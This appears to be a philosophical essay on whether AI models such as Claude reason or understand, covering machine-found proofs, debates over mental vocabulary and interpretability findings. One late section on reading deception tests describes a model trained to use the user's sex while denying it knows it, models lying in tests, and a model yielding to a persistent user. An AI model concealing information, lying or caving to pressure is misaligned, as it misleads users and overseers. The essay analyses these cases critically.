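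These discoveries rule out the sceptical explanation that a model copied its answer from its training text, which couldn't have contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or an algorithm that most experts believed impossible. The model must have combined known ideas in ways that nobody had recorded, which is also how human mathematicians usually work. On Buckner's minimal account of inference, this is strong evidence of reasoning. It is not enough for Boghossian, who requires the reasoner to take the premises to support the conclusion. A Lean check can't show that the model did so, because it applies only to the finished proof and not to the process that produced it.

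Both proofs also leave open how much the model understood. Hexagon, the website that hosts the 3-SAT paper, labels it "Human understanding: some parts" but has no corresponding label for the model's understanding.

### Understanding as grasp

The odd numbers, added in order from 1, always total a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. One pupil verifies the rule by algebra, noting that n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². Another pictures a square of dots and sees that each odd number is an L-shaped border that makes the square one dot wider. Both have a proof and know that the rule is true, but the second pupil seems to understand better *why* it is true.

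The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig holds that understanding requires grasping how pieces of information explain and support one another. Alison Hills describes this grasp as a set of abilities, including following another person's explanation of why something is so, explaining it in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion when the case is slightly different. The pupil who sees the borders can probably work out the sum of the first n *even* numbers. Each is one more than the corresponding odd number, so the total is n² + n.

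There is some evidence that Claude grasped connections in the Riemann proof. The simpler problem has a feature that whole numbers lack, and Claude worked out how to use theta lifts in its place. It also helped make the proof more than 200 times shorter, which is hard to do without distinguishing what the argument needs from what it does not. But Sernau and his colleagues took part in the shortening, and a person using Lean can discover that a passage is unnecessary by deleting it and running the check again. The public record does not show how much of the work required understanding the whole proof.

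The evidence that Claude could explain the proof is weaker. Alpöge used a summary by Claude for parts of the argument outside his expertise, and warned that his paraphrase might make no sense. Claude also helped with Rubinstein's guide, which gives a clear route through the proof but leaves the hardest part unproved. This is weak evidence that Claude can't explain the result, because Rubinstein finished the second version of the guide two days after the announcement, and a human author might need months to write a good account of a much shorter proof.

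Claude and Alpöge extended their method from the zeta function to the Dirichlet L-functions, which is some evidence that Claude can handle new cases. However, Alpöge was still involved, and the extension was part of the original project. Nobody seems to have tested systematically whether Claude can say what would happen if an assumption were changed, or which parts of the method would help with a different theorem.

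Anyone designing such a test would also have to specify whether it tested a single run of the network or the larger system of many runs, stored files and Lean. At about four characters to a token, 17 million lines of 100 characters come to roughly 400 million tokens, far more than a model can read at once, so no single run can have read the whole proof. If anything understood all of it, perhaps the larger system did. Dozens of mathematicians similarly divided the work of classifying the finite simple groups over several decades, and each understood only some of the proof.

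One good test would use a function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described in 1936. It has a mirror symmetry like that of the zeta function, but some of its zeros lie off the line. A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis must therefore fail at some step when this function replaces zeta, and someone who understood the proof could find that step and explain the failure. An examiner could ask Claude to do this in a new conversation, without Lean, and have number theorists judge the answer. Searle would say that even a perfect answer did not amount to understanding, but on Hills's account it would be the sort of evidence that is missing. The examiner would have to insist on the exact step, because textbooks already contain the general answer that zeta, unlike the other function, can be written as a product over the primes.

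## Proposals to restrict, qualify or redefine the words

If Claude found the exact step at which the Riemann proof fails for the Davenport–Heilbronn function, a journalist would still have to decide whether to write that Claude understands the proof. That decision depends partly on evidence. If earlier use of "understand" left such cases open, it is also partly a choice about how to use the word, and people have given very different advice about that choice.

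### Holding the words back

In his 1976 essay "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what programmers hope the parts of a program will do. A researcher who hopes to write a program that understands English may call its main loop UNDERSTAND, and soon he and his readers mistake the name for a description. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether the researcher could convince anybody that G0034 did some of the work of understanding. He thought the name of the General Problem Solver, a famous early program, had caused needless excitement, and that "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have been better.

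This advice is harder to follow with a neural network, because nobody wrote its parts, and researchers need some idea of what a part does before they can test it. A suggestive name can help by giving them predictions to test. If a probe detects truth, for example, it shouldn't classify both a sentence and its negation as true. Levinstein and Herrmann used this requirement to show that an early probe failed on "Penguins cannot fly". A neutral name like G0034 wouldn't have suggested that test. A suggestive name does harm when people accept it without testing what it implies.

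In 2019 the philosophers Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina made a milder request, that AI researchers take care with rich psychological terms such as "awareness", "agency" and "theory of mind" (the ability to work out what others think and want). Psychologists have argued for decades about which experiments show that a chimpanzee has a theory of mind, and a researcher who attributes one to a network after a single test ignores that debate. Shevlin and Halina did not want to ban the terms, since they thought AI researchers and psychologists had much to learn from each other. The drawback of their advice is that a careful author has to learn a second literature and may find no agreed standard in it. Psychologists still disagree, for example, about what insight is in people.

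Even plain verbs can suggest more than a writer intends. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out that "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" gives the program the grammatical role of a speaker. They recommend describing each capacity separately.

### Burundi and the pot of water

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) advises researchers to keep reminding themselves how the systems work, and to be careful with words like "believes" and "thinks", especially when they talk to politicians or the press. He imagines that Alice asks both her friend Bob and a simple chatbot which country lies south of Rwanda. Both answer "Burundi", and she might remark that both of them knew. Shanahan does not object to this as a casual remark, since people also say that a phone thinks it is in the car park without meaning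 it literally. But chatbots converse so well that people may take such words literally when they are applied to chatbots.

One of Shanahan's reasons is that the network only models which words are likely to follow others. Knowing that "Burundi" is a likely next word is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Similarly, someone can know that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know. The distinction is sound, but to conclude that a network has only the first kind of knowledge would be the redescription fallacy. Shanahan also wrote that the network's internal mechanisms could not be sensitive to truth, but the later experiments with truth probes count against this.

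Shanahan's other reason has held up better. He thinks a system can have beliefs in the full sense only if it has some way to check what it says against the world. Bob, for example, can look at a map, ask a neighbour and change his mind.

Some readers took Shanahan to mean that a chatbot is *just* a next-token predictor and could never believe anything. He rejects that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). When he says that models do not literally have beliefs, he means that "belief" is not always appropriate for a model, even where it would be for a person who said the same thing. He now describes a scale that starts with the bare network, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. The next steps are a chatbot, a system that also takes in images, one that can look up web pages and run code, and finally a robot. "Belief" needs fewer caveats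 with each step up. For example, a robot could go and see whether a pot is full of water, which a simple chatbot can't do. Many systems that people use in 2026 search the web and run code, so by Shanahan's own standard his 2022 warning applies to them less strongly.

Shanahan treats reasoning separately because a logical inference can be valid whatever its terms mean. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky. A system can therefore draw that conclusion without any contact with the world. Shanahan does doubt whether a language model's arguments can be trusted as fully as those of a theorem prover (a program that derives conclusions by fixed logical rules). A theorem prover deserves trust because each step of its computation corresponds to a valid step of the argument. To trust a language model as fully, someone would have to look inside it and find a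 similar mechanism.

Refusing to apply these words to AI can also mislead people. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, observes that most people who say AI can't really think conclude a good deal from this, such as that it can't discover anything new, or that it can't plan and so isn't especially dangerous. He published this at the end of September, and in October a Claude model found the 3-SAT algorithm, which disproved the first of these conclusions. Masley objects to mental language when it implies abilities a system lacks, and to avoiding such language when that implies the system lacks abilities it has.

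### Zombie reasoning

In *Why we should be talking about zombie reasoning*, Rebecca Lowe recommends adding "zombie" to all verbs like "reason" when they are applied to AI, so that AI does zombie reasoning, zombie deciding and zombie evaluating. The term comes from a thought experiment about a being that looks and behaves exactly like you but has no inner experience. Lowe doesn't insist that everyone adopt her phrase, and she accepts that words can change their meanings. But she thinks loose talk of AI reasoning makes people less aware of what is new about AI and leaves them open to manipulation.

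Her argument is roughly this:

1. Reasoning requires phenomenal consciousness, which means that there is something it is like to be the reasoner.
2. AI models have no phenomenal consciousness.
3. So AI models do not reason, however good their outputs are.

She supports the second premise largely by arguing that models are not alive. Many people would grant the premise anyway, and Masley neither assumes nor argues that it is false. He rejects the first premise, using Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness, in which information is available to many parts of a mind at once. In his view, thinking and understanding mostly depend on neither kind, and where they do depend on consciousness, it is access consciousness, which current models can reproduce. He compares "think" with "lift". Only people and animals, which are conscious, used to lift things, but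 nobody objects to saying that a forklift lifts a crate.

The forklift example shows only that some activities of conscious beings don't require consciousness, and Lowe could say that reasoning does. The experiment in which a hidden premise made its conclusion easier to process is better evidence, because it suggests that people draw some simple inferences from information they never consciously saw. Lowe can reply that such processing, like the driver's steering, is not the self-aware deliberation she means by "reasoning". The word can be used that way, but that would exclude much of what psychologists study as reasoning.

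Her premise is more convincing for words like "happy" than for words like "reason". She quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who joked that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, "makes the Moltbots happy", and she asks what this could mean if the agents have no inner life. It is hard to see what would be left of happiness without feeling. But if your zombie twin did your tax return, it would work through the same receipts by the same steps and arrive at the same refund, even though it felt nothing.

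Another problem with the label "zombie reasoning" is that it suggests a model lacks only experience, since a philosophers' zombie does everything a person's brain does, but without experience. Whether the model's process resembles a person's is also in dispute. Lawrence and Maasch use "reasoning zombie" for a system that lacks a valid process, whether or not it is conscious, so a model could be a zombie in Lowe's sense but not in theirs.

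A reader who commented on Lowe's essay suggested using "conscious reasoning" for the narrower activity and "reasoning" for the broader one. *Machine understanding* (2026) treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and recommends specifying the system, the target and the relation. Under this proposal, the journalist could write that a single run of Claude, without Lean, can explain where the short version of the proof uses a certain property of zeta. This is much clumsier than "Claude understands the proof" and too long for a headline, but a reader would know what to expect of Claude.

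### Metaphors that do some work

In *Evolving Minds, Evolving Language*, the philosopher Matthieu Queloz argues that people are using metaphors when they say that models "understand" or "reason", and that such metaphors are one way a language adapts to new circumstances. He thinks people on both sides have missed this.

He draws on the psychologist Dedre Gentner's work on how people interpret metaphors. Someone who hears "the motor complained" compares the motor with a person, rather than looking up a second meaning of "complain". She carries over what fits, perhaps that the motor made a strained noise and that something is wrong with it, but not that it has a grievance.

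Queloz describes a concept as connecting the grounds for applying it with the consequences of applying it. The grounds for saying that a person understands something include that she grasps connections and copes with new cases. The consequences include that others may trust her on the subject and that she is conscious and answerable for what she says. In people, all of these usually occur together. When someone applies the word to a model, each consequence has to be checked separately, and a model might warrant trust on a subject without being responsible for what it says.

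Queloz holds that people who work with models need some of the inferences that come with "understand", and that plainer descriptions don't supply them. Loose talk is different, because a man who says that his phone thinks it is in the car park could say instead that its location data is wrong and lose only brevity. A sceptic who insists that a model only matches patterns will still want to know whether those patterns reflect how a subject works or are accidents of the training text. Queloz argues that drawing this distinction brings back much of what the word "understanding" conveyed.

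However, metaphors are usually false if taken literally. Motors, for example, don't literally complain. A sceptic could therefore accept everything Queloz says and add that models do not literally understand anything. Figdor, who takes the opposite, literalist view, would say that the verb may refer to the same activity in people and models. If the argument from samples succeeds, the word was never a metaphor, just as it is not a metaphor to call the ice on Jupiter's moons water. Queloz can answer that metaphors can become literal through use. People who say that water runs, for example, no longer notice a comparison with legs. But this only explains how a sentence could come to count as literally true, not whether it already is.

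### Understanding by mechanism

Queloz is less wary of literal language in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), written with Pierre Beckmann. They say that what researchers have found inside networks can justify attributing understanding in a "non-metaphorical" sense. This is hard to reconcile with the metaphor view, unless they are proposing a new sense of the word. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three varieties of understanding, each with its own mechanism.

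Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding. Conceptual understanding requires a network to have an internal feature that connects many descriptions of one thing. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which responded to the bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model said it was the bridge. State-of-the-world understanding requires the network to connect features into facts and keep them up to date, as Othello-GPT did with its map of the board. Principled understanding requires a general rule to replace many memorised facts.

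Their main example of a general rule comes from a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12. In this arithmetic, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. At first the network memorised the sums it had seen and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all of them right. The researchers found that it was turning numbers into angles on a circle and adding the angles. In simplified form, it gave each possible answer c to 55 + 71 the score

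> S(c) = Σ cos(2πk(55 + 71 − c) / 113)

where the sum runs over five values of k. If c is 13, then 55 + 71 − c is 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 5, the highest possible. The network needed several values of k because with k = 1 alone, the wrong answer 12 would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer's 1.

This definition lets researchers look for "understanding" subject by subject. But a network often runs several mechanisms at once, so a model could contain the mechanism that constitutes understanding and still produce a given answer by a shortcut. Othello-GPT, for example, seemed to rely less on its map of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules then worked well enough.

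### Concepts that travel

The philosopher Martin Stokhof doubts that any single definition would suffice. In *On Travelling Concepts* (2025), he argues that a concept changes a little as people carry it from one practice to another. An explanation of why a friend is angry differs in kind from an explanation of an experimental result, but both are real explanations. Similarly, people say that someone understands calculus well for a schoolboy, but they expect more of an engineer.

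Stokhof follows Wittgenstein in treating understanding as an ability rather than a hidden state. In people, this ability involves more than using words. If someone says that Amsterdam is in the Netherlands but can't find either on a map, we would hesitate to say that she knows where Amsterdam is. He concludes that a chatbot without a body can't understand language in the way people do, and that anyone who says it does understand is "forking the concept" into two. The two might merge again if AI systems came to take part in human activities in ways sufficiently similar to people's, which depends partly on the systems and partly on whether people accept them.

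His view explains why the dispute has no agreed test, but gives the journalist little help with tomorrow's article. He also thinks that a system trained on random grammatical sentences would have the same structure as one trained on real text, which is doubtful. The small transformer that Ravfogel and colleagues studied learned to separate true statements from false ones because true statements tend to occur together, a pattern that random sentences would lack.

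### Relying on a model's explanation

The choice of words can affect what people do. Suppose a patient asks a model whether she can take two medicines together. The answer is no, with a clear explanation of how one slows the breakdown of the other. If a pharmacist had given this answer, the patient would probably conclude that the pharmacist understood the subject and ask about a third medicine too.

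Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, argue that people have the concept of understanding largely because it helps them decide whom to trust and learn from. Nobody can watch a pharmacist handle a thousand cases before relying on her, so people look for quicker signs that she will cope with an unusual one, and a principled explanation is one of the best.

Explaining a subject well and handling it well are less closely connected in a model than in a person. A model has learned from many good explanations, so it may give a convincing explanation of medicines it is often wrong about. It may also be reliable but unable to explain its answers. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that a system trained only to predict accurately will tend towards "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated for people to follow. People, by contrast, need to show others what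 they understand and to teach it, which pushes them towards simple principles.

A patient may trust the model too much about the third medicine if she has read that it understands pharmacology, or ignore a correct warning about the first two if she has read that it only predicts text. Knowing how often the model is right about combinations that are rare in its training text would help her more.

### Reading a test of deception

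Suppose a company reports that its model lied in 12 of 100 tests. On the usual account, a liar says something she believes to be false and wants someone else to believe it. Stokhof uses a similar idea in discussing models that invent court cases, saying that people who pass off fiction as truth do so knowingly. If models have no beliefs, the company's report is strictly false, and a reader who thinks they have none might ignore it.

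Cooney and colleagues trained a model to treat the user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's sex. One can describe the result without the words "lie" and "believe" by saying that some information shaped the model's translation and that the model then denied having it. The result is worrying whether or not the information amounted to a belief.

A reader who assumes the model has beliefs can also go wrong. The testers may have counted a false answer as a lie whenever the model had answered the same question correctly elsewhere. In some of the 12 cases, the model could then have made a mistake or given in to a persistent user, as the model that agreed about Lyon did. If the prompt told the model to play a spy, the false statement may be part of the role. Shanahan notes that people can use mental words more freely if they treat what a model does as role play. To tell these cases apart, a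 reader needs to know whether the correct information was active when the model gave the false answer, and whether the false answers served some consistent aim. The distinction matters in practice because better training data may fix mistakes but would do little about concealment.

### Changing the subject

In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that replacing an everyday concept with a more exact scientific one changes the subject. His objection applies to any redefinition. He compared such a replacement to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. A person who asks whether a model understands her may likewise feel that an answer about angles on a circle changes the subject.

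One reply to the objection that a new definition changes the subject is that there may never have been a single subject. Stokhof says that no fixed meaning of "understanding" determines what to say about AI systems, and the same could be true of "reasoning" if its samples left several extensions open. The islanders who had seen only birds had not settled whether an aeroplane was an "ave", so they could decide either way without abandoning an earlier meaning. But the reply works only if the samples did leave the matter open. If Lowe is right that consciousness is part of what the samples of reasoning share, a definition that leaves it out does change the subject.

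The reply also doesn't excuse changing the grounds for using a word while keeping the old consequences. A company can reasonably define a "reasoning model" as one that writes a long text before it answers. But if it then invites customers in its advertisements to rely on the model as they would on a person who had thought the matter through, it owes them evidence that such reliance is justified, which the definition doesn't provide.
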